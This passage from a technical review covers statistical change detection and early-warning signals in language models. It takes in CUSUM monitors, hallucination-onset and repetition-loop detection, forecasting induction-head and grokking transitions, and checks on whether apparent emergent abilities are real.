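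Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a stored set of ordinary examples. The guarantee then holds only as the set grows, although 30 examples were enough in their tests. In one test, they raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed yes/no questions about the reviews and bet on the ones whose answers seemed to be shifting. This detector was the fastest of those not given the shift in advance.

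They also replayed notes from an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes for doctors, from the 60 days before and after a known model update in a rheumatology department. Detectors that learned what to bet on caught the update substantially faster than those with fixed measures. The alarm was correct, but many doctors reported that the update had improved the notes. A monitor like this can detect a change but not whether it is harmful.

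### Catching a hallucination as it starts

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes making such alarms a standard part of running language models. The operator would score each interaction, for example on calibration or refusals, and test the stream of scores for a change. An alarm could then trigger an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The article is a position paper without experiments. It treats internal representations as optional because outsiders often can't access them, although developers can.

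*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tests the idea within single responses. The change point is the first token of a hallucination, as marked by human annotators in a public collection of model responses. Of the 2,700 responses in the test set, 943 contain at least one hallucination. The detectors use 33 features of each token, including text statistics and the model's token probabilities, but no activations.

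Itkin estimates the divergence between the features of faithful and hallucinated tokens at 3.5. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical limit is therefore 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token alone | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token alone | 17.9 | 40% |
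| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The fastest detector caught the fewest onsets, and averaging the delay over only caught onsets excludes the hard cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm budget also allows many false alarms. Responses average about 120 tokens, so if false alarms came at random, about 70% of responses without a hallucination would trigger one. Itkin points out that keeping this share to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 tokens.

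Accumulating evidence across tokens helped less than improving the score for each token. The recurrent network detected the change 19 tokens sooner than the linear classifier. About 13 of those tokens came from replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one, 4.5 came from accumulating evidence with CUSUM, and the rest was within the noise. The network's score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, which by itself raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens.

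CUSUM also responds to changes in the average, but the features differed mainly in their spread. Their averages alone provided only 0.40 units. Itkin suggests that probes of the model's internal state might supply features whose average shifts more clearly. The results come from one collection of responses, so the exact delays may not hold for other models or tasks.

### Readings that depend on each other

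Itkin's formula predicted 5.9 tokens, but the network took 11.5. The formula assumes independent readings, whereas the network's scores for consecutive tokens had a correlation of 0.94.

When readings depend on each other, the standard formulas give a threshold h that is too low. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of a long sum is then three times what it would be with independent readings. To keep false alarms equally rare, h has to be roughly three times as high, and the detection delay grows in proportion. A monitor can also create dependence itself, for example by tracking the average of the last 20 readings, since neighbouring averages share 19 of them.

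This correction is unreliable over short periods. For Itkin's detector, the formula that accounts for dependence predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, eleven times the actual delay, because the detector usually caught a hallucination before the correlation had faded. Itkin attributes the gap between 5.9 and 11.5 tokens to this short timescale, on which neither version of the formula is exact. Running the monitor over long stretches of real, unchanged data is a safer way to set the threshold.

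Dependence between streams causes a similar problem. If each pair of the 100 heads has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their average is 0.33 instead of 0.1. By the formula, detecting a shift of a tenth in every head then takes about 200 steps instead of 18. Some correlation is likely because heads in the same model process the same test inputs and build on each other's output. An analyst can correct for these correlations after measuring them on unchanged data.

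### A baseline that is already moving

CUSUM assumes a constant normal level, but almost everything drifts during training. Suppose a reading rises steadily by 0.01 standard deviations per step. After 50 steps it exceeds k = 0.5, and about 28 steps later the sum passes 4 and triggers an alarm, although nothing sudden happened.

A baseline that follows the readings creates the opposite problem. Franck and colleagues report that quality control normally uses a fixed baseline, while machine-learning researchers mostly use the average of all readings so far. If the level rises by one standard deviation after 50 readings, the running average will have absorbed half of the rise 50 readings later. The remaining half no longer exceeds k, so the sum stops growing. A change that hasn't set off the alarm by then probably never will. Making the average lag well behind the current reading delays this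 absorption but doesn't prevent it.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows how a moving baseline can make a monitor useless. Three language models each went through 30 dialogues of 100 turns, tracking something like the stock in several warehouses and answering a question every turn. With the full conversation in context, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell even in the dialogues where the questions never got harder, which Şenol had intended as examples of normal behaviour. For most versions of the accuracy monitor, no threshold could keep false alarms in those dialogues to 5%.

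### Thresholds that don't transfer

To remove the collapse, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. The remaining changes were planned shifts in question difficulty. These dialogues therefore test the detectors but do not show whether a model's internal mechanism changed.

Şenol developed a CUSUM rule for accuracy on GPT‑4o‑mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama‑3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B, counting only alarms within 33 turns of a change. The rule failed partly because of a design flaw: it averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some dialogues had already changed at turn 34.

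A later version without this flaw caught 14 of 18 with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. But the threshold still didn't transfer well. It had raised no false alarms in the 12 steady GPT‑4o‑mini dialogues, but it raised 3 in the 12 steady Llama dialogues. Both versions also need the correct answer at every turn, which an operator rarely has. A rule based on whether the model's reasoning contradicted itself doesn't need the answers, but it raised false alarms in half of the steady Llama dialogues.

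A single conversation may contain too little evidence to detect a change. In Şenol's simulations, where accuracy was normally 80%, detectors reliably caught only drops of about 50 percentage points in one 100-turn dialogue, while the planned changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Pooling six dialogues reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. But if only one of the 18 conversations goes wrong, pooling again dilutes the drop.

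Checking a threshold also takes more data without internal changes than researchers often have. Even if a monitor raises no alarm in all 12 steady dialogues, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, an analyst would need 59 steady dialogues with no alarms. The threshold must be checked again for every new model, and Shire and Kim's results with frozen probes suggest that even an ordinary update can make an old threshold invalid.

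Measuring detection rates also requires test cases in which the time of the change is known. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that its monitor of model reasoning still lacks such labelled change points. It adds that a detector with a valid false-alarm guarantee may still miss errors in meaning, because the guarantee covers only the number the detector tracks.

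### When the users change

A monitor on live traffic also reacts to changes in what people ask. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 1% of ordinary ones. If dangerous requests grow from 1% to 3% of traffic, the overall refusal rate nearly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.7%, although the model hasn't changed. Xie lists other outside causes, including new groups of users, updates to the documents the model searches, and deliberate attacks. Scoring each type of request separately helps if the operator can sort requests reliably.

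Sending the same prompts every time prevents changes in what users ask from affecting the measurement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) did this with 53 commercial and public endpoints, the addresses through which customers' programs reach a model. The method looks for prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a small change to the model tends to make one of them much more likely than the other. After collecting 50 reference answers per prompt, the researchers requested three new ones every day for 23 days. They found eight endpoints whose answers changed and stayed changed. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

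A change counted as lasting only if it followed at least four days below the threshold and preceded at least four days above it. This rule filters out brief disturbances but delays confirmation by four days. Because the prompts are chosen for their sensitivity, they can reveal that a model has changed without showing which behaviour is affected. A developer worried about one kind of request would have to include requests of that kind in the fixed set and keep a separate CUSUM for them.

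## Warning before behaviour changes

A CUSUM accumulates evidence only after its readings have shifted. If the readings measure behaviour, even an ideal detector raises its alarm after the model has started to behave differently. An earlier warning requires a forecast, for example, that a model will begin to copy repeated text between steps 6,300 and 6,600.

An analyst can forecast a behaviour change by detecting an internal change that reliably precedes it. Suppose a behaviour appears 1,000 training steps after the internal change, and the detector takes 300 steps to detect that change. The developer then has 700 steps of lead time. If the gap varies widely between runs, or the behaviour often fails to follow, even a perfect detector may be useless for forecasting.

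Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for warnings before behaviour changes is retrospective. Researchers usually derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to saved checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did in their work on grokking, so they already know that the behaviour will appear.

### Slow recovery and growing fluctuations

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a warning sign called critical slowing down, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind a change. A system in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance, but more slowly as the state loses stability. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the fluctuations grow and successive readings become more alike.

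If the system returns at rate k, a displacement x shrinks as

x(t) = x(0)e^(−kt),

so recovery takes roughly 1/k, which grows without limit as k approaches zero. In training, the rate depends on the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum with curvature h, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η leaves a fraction 1 − ηh of the displacement. The table uses η = 0.1, and its last column gives the variance of the fluctuations relative to the variance of a single random disturbance.

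| Curvature | Displacement left after one step | Steps to halve it | Variance of the fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 90% | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 69 | 50 |

The fraction of a disturbance left after one step is also the correlation between consecutive readings, so a monitor can estimate it from the readings alone. Variance is a less reliable warning sign, because a smaller batch makes each update noisier even when the curvature stays the same.

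Random disturbances can also eventually push a system from one stable state to another, like a ball knocked over the ridge between two valleys. Recovery slows and fluctuations grow before the jump only if the valley the system is leaving flattens first, so a jump from a valley that keeps its shape comes without these warning signs.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking to a jump of this kind. In its simplified model, a network stays in a low-accuracy state until the noise of training pushes it over a barrier. The typical wait τ follows

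ln τ ∝ B/η,

where B is the batch size. Doubling the batch size squares the exponential factor, so a factor of 100 becomes 10,000. A developer could use this to shorten or lengthen the wait, but the fluctuations beforehand wouldn't show that a particular run was about to jump.

### Losses that start to move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a sign that should appear before both kinds of transition. They reason that a new ability affects many inputs at once. Before the ability works, training begins to move the weights along a direction those inputs share, so their losses fluctuate together even though they haven't yet dropped overall.

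The analyst records the loss on each of N test inputs at regular intervals and keeps the most recent readings in a sliding window. The covariance of two inputs' losses is the average, over the window, of the product of each loss's deviation from its mean. These covariances form an N × N matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N. Each eigenvalue gives the size of one independent pattern of fluctuation.

The warning signal is the variance of the eigenvalues, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity. They also calculate the participation ratio,

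(λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²),

which is roughly the number of patterns that contribute. With four test inputs, the two numbers behave like this:

| Fluctuations | Eigenvalues | Variance of the eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Mostly shared | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.43 | 1.17 |
| Mostly shared, all twice as large | 7.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 9.72 | 1.17 |

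The warning signal in the last row is four times as large as in the row above, although the losses are no more coordinated. A noisier stretch of training could therefore set off an alarm. Dividing the signal by the square of the average eigenvalue would prevent this, but the result would contain the same information as the participation ratio.

The value of 0 in the first row also can't be reached in practice, because a window of 20 readings on 100 inputs gives at most 19 eigenvalues above zero, even if every loss fluctuates independently. The analyst therefore has to take the normal level from a quiet stretch of the same run.

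The method needs no labels and little computation, since the model only has to process the test inputs. Hennick and Corlouer tried it on deep linear networks (stacks of layers without nonlinear steps), grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. They report that, with almost no tuning, the signal rose before the known transition in all four. Howe notes that they don't report lead times at a stated false-alarm rate or compare the method with simpler rules.

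Gradual learning may also trigger the signal. Suppose each of four losses falls steadily by 0.157 per reading over a window of 21 readings, with independent noise of variance 0.1. The eigenvalues are then about 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, as in the second row of the table, even though no sudden change is coming. Subtracting a straight line from each loss would remove this false signal, but not one caused by losses that curve smoothly within the window.

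The method also misses any change that doesn't affect the chosen test inputs, as does every monitor of this type. Losses can't move together unless at least two inputs are affected, and if a new ability matters for 1% of inputs, a random set of 100 has only a 26% chance of including two or more of them. Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge that larger models will require a more deliberate choice of inputs. A developer worried about a particular behaviour can include examples of it, but that brings back the need to guess what will change.

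Howe's own attempt at a label-free signal shows that a long lead time isn't enough to make a warning reliable. A measure computed from the spectrum of a grokking network's internals gave a lead of 34,200 steps in validation. It then failed a confirmation test that Howe had specified beforehand, raising false alarms in new runs that were unable to generalise. The measure had mostly been responding to Howe's changes to the training procedure, not to approaching generalisation. Hennick and Corlouer used a different measure, so this failure doesn't refute theirs.

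### Signals in runs that never change

Most grokking experiments end in grokking, which makes false alarms hard to count. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the commutator defect, a measure of how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. The paper covers 13 runs on SCAN, a task in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Twelve runs grokked, and in 11 of those the defect spiked beforehand, with 53% to 97% of the time to grokking remaining.

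Only one run didn't grok, so these results can't establish a false-alarm rate. The fitted formula for the lead time also fails within the range of the data. For a run that groks at 115,000 steps, about the slowest in the experiment, it gives a lead of around 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before the start of training. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adds that the size of the defect can be used only in retrospect to separate runs that grok from runs that don't.

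Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a bifurcation ratio that also needs no labels. Yang fits a simple clustering model to a network's activations during training and tracks its precision β, the inverse of the variance within a cluster. The critical precision is

β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. When β/β_c passes 1, it is no longer stable for all the cluster centres to sit at the same point, and they can separate. If λ_max is 4, this happens once the variance within a cluster falls below 4.

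In networks learning modular addition, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, while test accuracy rose at around step 8,900. But the ratio passed 1 just as early in three runs without weight decay, which did not generalise within 50,000 steps and ended with a higher ratio than the runs that grokked. Yang argues that the ratio and the strength of weight decay together predict whether a network will grok and roughly when. Since the ratio passed 1 at almost the same step with or without weight decay, nearly all of that prediction depends on weight decay, which the developer sets before training.

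These networks also processed their whole training set at every update, so there was no sampling noise to push them over a barrier. Sampling noise therefore can't be the only explanation of grokking.

Yang also trained an image model under altered settings. In two of the altered runs, the ratio diverged from a normal run's at epoch 2, and accuracy diverged at about epoch 10. One run ended with worse accuracy than normal and the other with better, so the early divergence didn't show whether the change would be harmful. Yang measured the eight-epoch lead using one seed per condition and thresholds chosen afterwards, and says it needs testing with several seeds before anyone treats it as a detection time.

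### Thirty runs and one precursor

Howe's language-model experiments are a much stricter test of forecasts because they include a known precursor and runs in which the ability can't form. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random seeds. In the artificial language they were trained on, each token depended on the one before it, and passages repeated at varying distances, so a model could learn to copy with induction heads but not by looking back a fixed number of tokens.

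Howe tried to forecast when a model's loss on repeated text would first be at least 2 nats lower than without copying for two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Howe compared this alarm with one based on the training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight.

| What raises the alarm | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead (steps) |
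|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the alarms came in the same order as the events. The two rules tied at 0.977, and Howe had planned to compare them on this number alone. A rule that detects an event while it is happening also gets the order right, so the comparison also had to include lead time. The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not indicate when the event would happen, as its correlation with the event was −0.03.

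The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Someone who had seen a few such runs could have forecast step 6,525 every time and been wrong by at most 875 steps. The precursor reduced that error considerably. Howe calibrated a forecast on 15 of the runs by measuring how far each event fell from its predicted step. For an interval meant to cover 90% of events, the standard method with 15 runs uses the largest of these errors as the margin. The intervals were about 300 steps wide and covered all 15 remaining events. With so few runs, the true coverage could still be as low as 82%, at 95% confidence.

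Howe then tested the rule, without changing it further, on new runs with different settings. The rule forecast that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This range contained all 10 events with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

The fixed gap failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a multiplier, forecasting that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. All 5 events in a third blind test, run at a learning rate Howe hadn't used before, fell within this range.

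The new rule covers more training speeds but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is more than four times as wide as the old one and includes most of the range of the original events. Covering five events with intervals this wide is only modest evidence for the rule. The observed multipliers were all between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval might have worked, but it would need testing on new runs.

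### Runs in which the ability can't form

Howe measured false alarms on 15 runs in which the models would never learn to copy. Ten models trained on text without repetition, so induction had no benefit, and five had only one layer, so they couldn't form the usual two-step circuit. None of the runs set off the alarm.

In the runs without repetition, each token depended only on the one before it. Attending to earlier tokens could not improve a model's predictions, so previous-token heads never formed. The precursor therefore gave none of the false alarms Howe had predicted, but this was an easy test to pass.

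Howe then built a harder language, in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. Previous-token heads now improved predictions whether or not the model could learn induction. The simple rule raised false alarms between steps 650 and 4,400 in all 10 runs where induction couldn't form. A precursor that is useful for something else can form without the ability it is supposed to predict.

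A combined rule avoided these false alarms by requiring the previous-token score and an early, partial improvement in copying to pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. In the harder language, it raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs where copying did develop, the alarm came a median of 1,900 steps beforehand, and the order of the alarms across runs exactly matched the order in which copying developed.

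The combined rule gives its warning after copying starts to improve but before it jumps. Because the rule requires some improvement, it is unlikely to give a false alarm in a run where the model can't learn to copy. Counting the best rule for each language, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%. A harder test would use runs in which copying begins to develop and then stalls.

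This is a preprint by a single author, and no one appears to have replicated it independently yet. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository, not with a third party, and reports the ones that failed. The forecasts cover one ability, and researchers already knew its precursor.

Public checkpoints support the order of the two changes but not the forecasts. Howe found that the precursor appeared before copying in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo 2, the previous-token score had reached 0.22 after a billion training tokens, when repetition didn't yet help the model. Copying had appeared by 21 billion tokens, but that interval is too long to show how far apart the two changes were.

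*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion parameters. Induction heads appeared one or two checkpoints before the ability they support, while previous-token heads appeared at the same checkpoint as the ability they support. The paper doesn't test Howe's gap between previous-token heads and copying, because it compares each kind of head with its own ability. It also found that different heads took over induction later in training, so a forecaster should track the highest score across all heads instead of following a few chosen in advance.

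### Alarms before a response goes wrong

The distinction between detecting and warning also matters within a single response. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that get stuck in a repetitive loop until they reach the token limit. The failure has a clear onset, the first token of the first loop. An alarm before this token gives the operator a chance to stop or redirect the response, while a later alarm can only cut the loop short.

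The researchers collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the marks in the test data. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise both the loop and the 256 tokens before it. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm, and kept it fixed after that. The table gives the results for probes that read the models' unmodified activations.

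| Model | Loops that raised an alarm | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages for first alarms count only the loops that triggered an alarm. The comparison with random alarms is needed because an alarm placed at random sometimes precedes the loop by chance.

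The probe detected almost every failure on Mistral, but usually after the failure had begun. It didn't flag tokens more often as a loop approached, so even its early alarms may not have been responses to the coming failure. Mistral may contain no readable sign of a loop until the loop starts. That would resemble a jump without warning, although De Negri and colleagues didn't test for one.

An ordinary evaluation would have hidden this difference. The Mistral probe had an AUROC of 0.99 for telling looping responses from healthy ones. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response reached the token limit scored even higher, at 0.9995, even though it could never give advance warning. On Apertus, the AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but just before the loop, the probe at the best layer flagged seven times the share of tokens that the probe at the worst layer did.

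De Negri and colleagues also trained small LoRA adapters below the probes. The adapters more than doubled the share of the last 256 tokens before the loop that were flagged, but many of the added flags came much earlier in the response. The first alarm preceded the loop only slightly more often. The adapters also require a second pass through part of the model.

The warnings transferred poorly to new types of prompt. On programming and medical questions, which the probes hadn't trained on, the share of first alarms that came early fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, although the probes still raised an alarm for nearly every loop. Part of the success on Apertus and Llama may also come from response length, since loops in those models usually began after a healthy response would have ended.

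### Scoring a warning

Lead time, like detection delay, trades off against false alarms, so the analyst fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate and then compares lead times at that rate.

The event also has to be defined beforehand. Howe originally dated an ability to the moment it reached half of its maximum in that run. In one Pythia model, a single outlier late in training raised the maximum and shifted the date. Nobody knows the maximum during a live run, either. Howe replaced this definition with an absolute level that a model must reach twice in a row.

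Leaving out missed events makes lead times look better than they are, as it did with the detection delays in Itkin's study of hallucinations. If a monitor warns 1,000 steps ahead of four events and misses another six, the median lead is 1,000 steps if the misses are left out, but zero if each miss counts as a lead of zero. Scoring rules can also penalise the alarms that an operator wants most. Itkin counted an alarm before the first hallucinated token as a miss, because the study measured detection, not early warning.

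An evaluation that mixes early and late alarms can hide poor early warning. De Negri and colleagues cite a medical example from Kamran and colleagues (2024), who tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had begun to respond to a suspected infection, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model's predictions seem to have depended partly on the doctors' own suspicions.

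In research on predicting epileptic seizures, a forecast must state the period in which the seizure should occur, because otherwise random alarms can pass for successful predictions. For example, a monitor that raises alarms at random, once per 1,000 steps on average, will "predict" 86% of events if any alarm in the preceding 2,000 steps counts as a warning. Every evaluation should therefore include a random monitor with the same number of false alarms as the monitor being tested.

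Prediction intervals are well calibrated if they contain the event as often as stated, so 90% intervals should contain about nine events in ten. The analyst should also report the intervals' width, since an interval that spans the whole run always contains the event but doesn't help the developer predict when it will happen.

How many false alarms to accept depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. Barez and colleagues describe an argument by Biderman and colleagues about forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular training text. A false alarm means discarding a cheap trial run, while a miss means paying for a full training run whose model then leaks the text, so the developer should accept more false alarms to avoid misses. If an alarm halts an expensive training run, it may be better to accept more misses to avoid false alarms.

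The developer has to make all of these choices before the test runs begin, and repeat the test when the training procedure changes. In Howe's grokking experiments, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but most of that lead disappeared when Howe modified the training. The forecaster had avoided false alarms by relying on the size of the weights, which the modifications changed.

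Few developers could run such a test on their largest models, because they usually train each one only once and have no version in which the ability can't form. Howe suggests building a collection of blocked runs, either by removing the data that an ability depends on or by changing the architecture. The collection would have to include runs in which the precursor is useful for some other purpose, because the simple rule failed on those.

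## Checking that an alarm marks a real change

Howe's blocked runs can show how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not whether a particular alarm is false. When real changes are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is good. If a change occurs in 2% of weeks, and the monitor catches 90% of changes but also alarms in 5% of the other weeks, nearly three alarms in four are false. The developer therefore has to check each one. Starting with the quickest checks makes sense, since rescoring stored answers takes minutes and repeating part of a training run can take weeks.

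### Causes outside the model

The quickest check is to measure an old checkpoint again. Its weights haven't changed, so any difference from the stored reading comes from the test inputs, the scoring code, the grader or the software that runs the model. Scoring the stored answers with both the old and current scoring code shows whether that code caused the difference. Running one checkpoint in both the training and serving software, and at higher numerical precision, tests the software that runs the model. These runs should use the same batch sizes as the live service, because the compiler bug that Anthropic found in 2025 appeared only at some batch sizes.

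Even when the grader stays the same, a jump in score can also mislead about what changed in the model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models that scored close to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, because they didn't answer in the required format. Guessing would give 25%, so a model that learns only the format can gain about 25 points without learning any of the subjects. Reading a few dozen answers is usually enough to spot this.

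Remeasuring an old checkpoint can't rule out the training settings as the cause of an alarm, because they change the model itself. The developer has to compare the date of the alarm with the log of learning rates and data mixtures. Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic representations in the 50 small Pythia runs moved roughly in line with the learning-rate schedule, with the most movement near step 2,000, when the warm-up ended. All the runs shared that schedule, so comparing them can't separate its effect from a reorganisation that would have happened anyway. An alarm that matches a change in the log can still mark a real change in the model, for example one caused by new data, and the match then suggests the cause.

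### Fresh inputs and a second metric

A monitor that tracks a hundred slices and reports the one that changed most will tend to exaggerate the change, because chance partly determines which slice that is. The developer should draw new inputs of the same kind and measure both checkpoints on them. If a 20-point drop shrinks to 3 points on the new inputs, most of the original drop was due to chance.

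The next step is to change the metric. In Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the subject is abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. The paper attributes many of these jumps to scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

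p^L,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

From 0.80 upwards, accuracy per token rises by five points with each row, and the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls by 0.5. The share of fully correct answers rises by 9, then 15, then 25 points. A small test adds to the illusion. In the top row, a model that gets half its tokens right would have a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it would appear to have no ability.

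Multiple-choice scoring counts a question as right only if the correct option has the highest probability. With two options, even a small shift in its probability, from 0.49 to 0.51, turns a wrong answer into a right one. If a model is about equally unsure on many questions, its answers can all flip at about the same time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. They took an image classifier whose accuracy rose smoothly and gave it credit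 only for getting several images in a row right, and its ability then seemed to appear suddenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" warns about multiple comparisons, since some jumps will appear by chance if researchers look at enough combinations of task, metric and model family. It puts the number of combinations in BIG-Bench at about a million, but its own figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for this to be a concern.

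The 92% is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends on how often benchmarks use those two metrics. The remaining 8% appeared under other metrics, which can also distort results, so it isn't a count of real jumps, though Zhao and colleagues cite it as the share of abilities that remain emergent.

Internal measurements can have the same fault. If every attention head's prefix-matching score rises gradually from 0.25 to 0.35, the number of heads scoring at least 0.3 can jump from none to all of them. The developer should look at the scores themselves before concluding from the count that the model changed suddenly.

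### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On four of their twelve tasks, including MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval, the models did no better than guessing until their average training loss fell to about 2.2. When the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer still began to rise at about the same loss.

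Du and colleagues' other continuous metric, the Brier score, had started improving earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. They point out that a lower score doesn't always mean better performance. For example, a model that always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each has an average Brier score of 1.02 if the correct answers are evenly spread. If it learns to give every option 0.25, the score improves to 0.75, but the model still does no better than chance. A developer should try more than one continuous metric, because each can change for reasons specific to how it is calculated.

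These results show that scoring thresholds don't explain every delayed start. But performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed 2.2, so the results don't show a sudden change.

Losses on single tokens are stronger evidence, because they involve no pass mark and no averaging over examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues rely on them, although their formula for dating changes also picks out gradual ones. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues that followed a million tokens through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs. The consistent timing is unlikely to be due to chance, but a shared training schedule might explain it.

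Hong and Hong answer the metric argument by reporting that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary size, jumped together in their small model. These measures describe the same text, so they would tend to move together, and several such jumps are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. An attention score or a fixed probe's reading is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on how anyone grades the output.

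Schaeffer and colleagues established that a jump in exact match is poor evidence of a jump in the model's underlying probabilities, though they say they don't claim sudden abilities are impossible. They compared the outputs of models of different sizes, so we can infer little from their results about what happens inside one model during training. The replies establish that some changes remain abrupt, or at least delayed, under smoother metrics. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism.

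A jump that comes from the metric can still matter to users. If a dangerous task requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 completes the task more than five times as often. The developer may therefore have good reason to delay the release even after concluding that no sudden internal change occurred.

### Comparing random seeds

Repeating the training run with a different random seed shows whether the change recurs. The developer should plot each run separately, because averaging can hide a jump. If ten runs each jump once from 0 to 1, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on up to step 10,000, their average rises by 0.1 every 1,000 steps and looks like gradual learning.

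Zhao and colleagues show how a gradual change in a model's chance of success can look like a sudden jump in ability. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Suppose success scores 100, failure scores 0, and the chance of success at four successive sizes is 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. The average rises steadily, but the most common result jumps from 0 to 100 between the second size and the third. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a jump and may conclude that the larger size made the ability possible.

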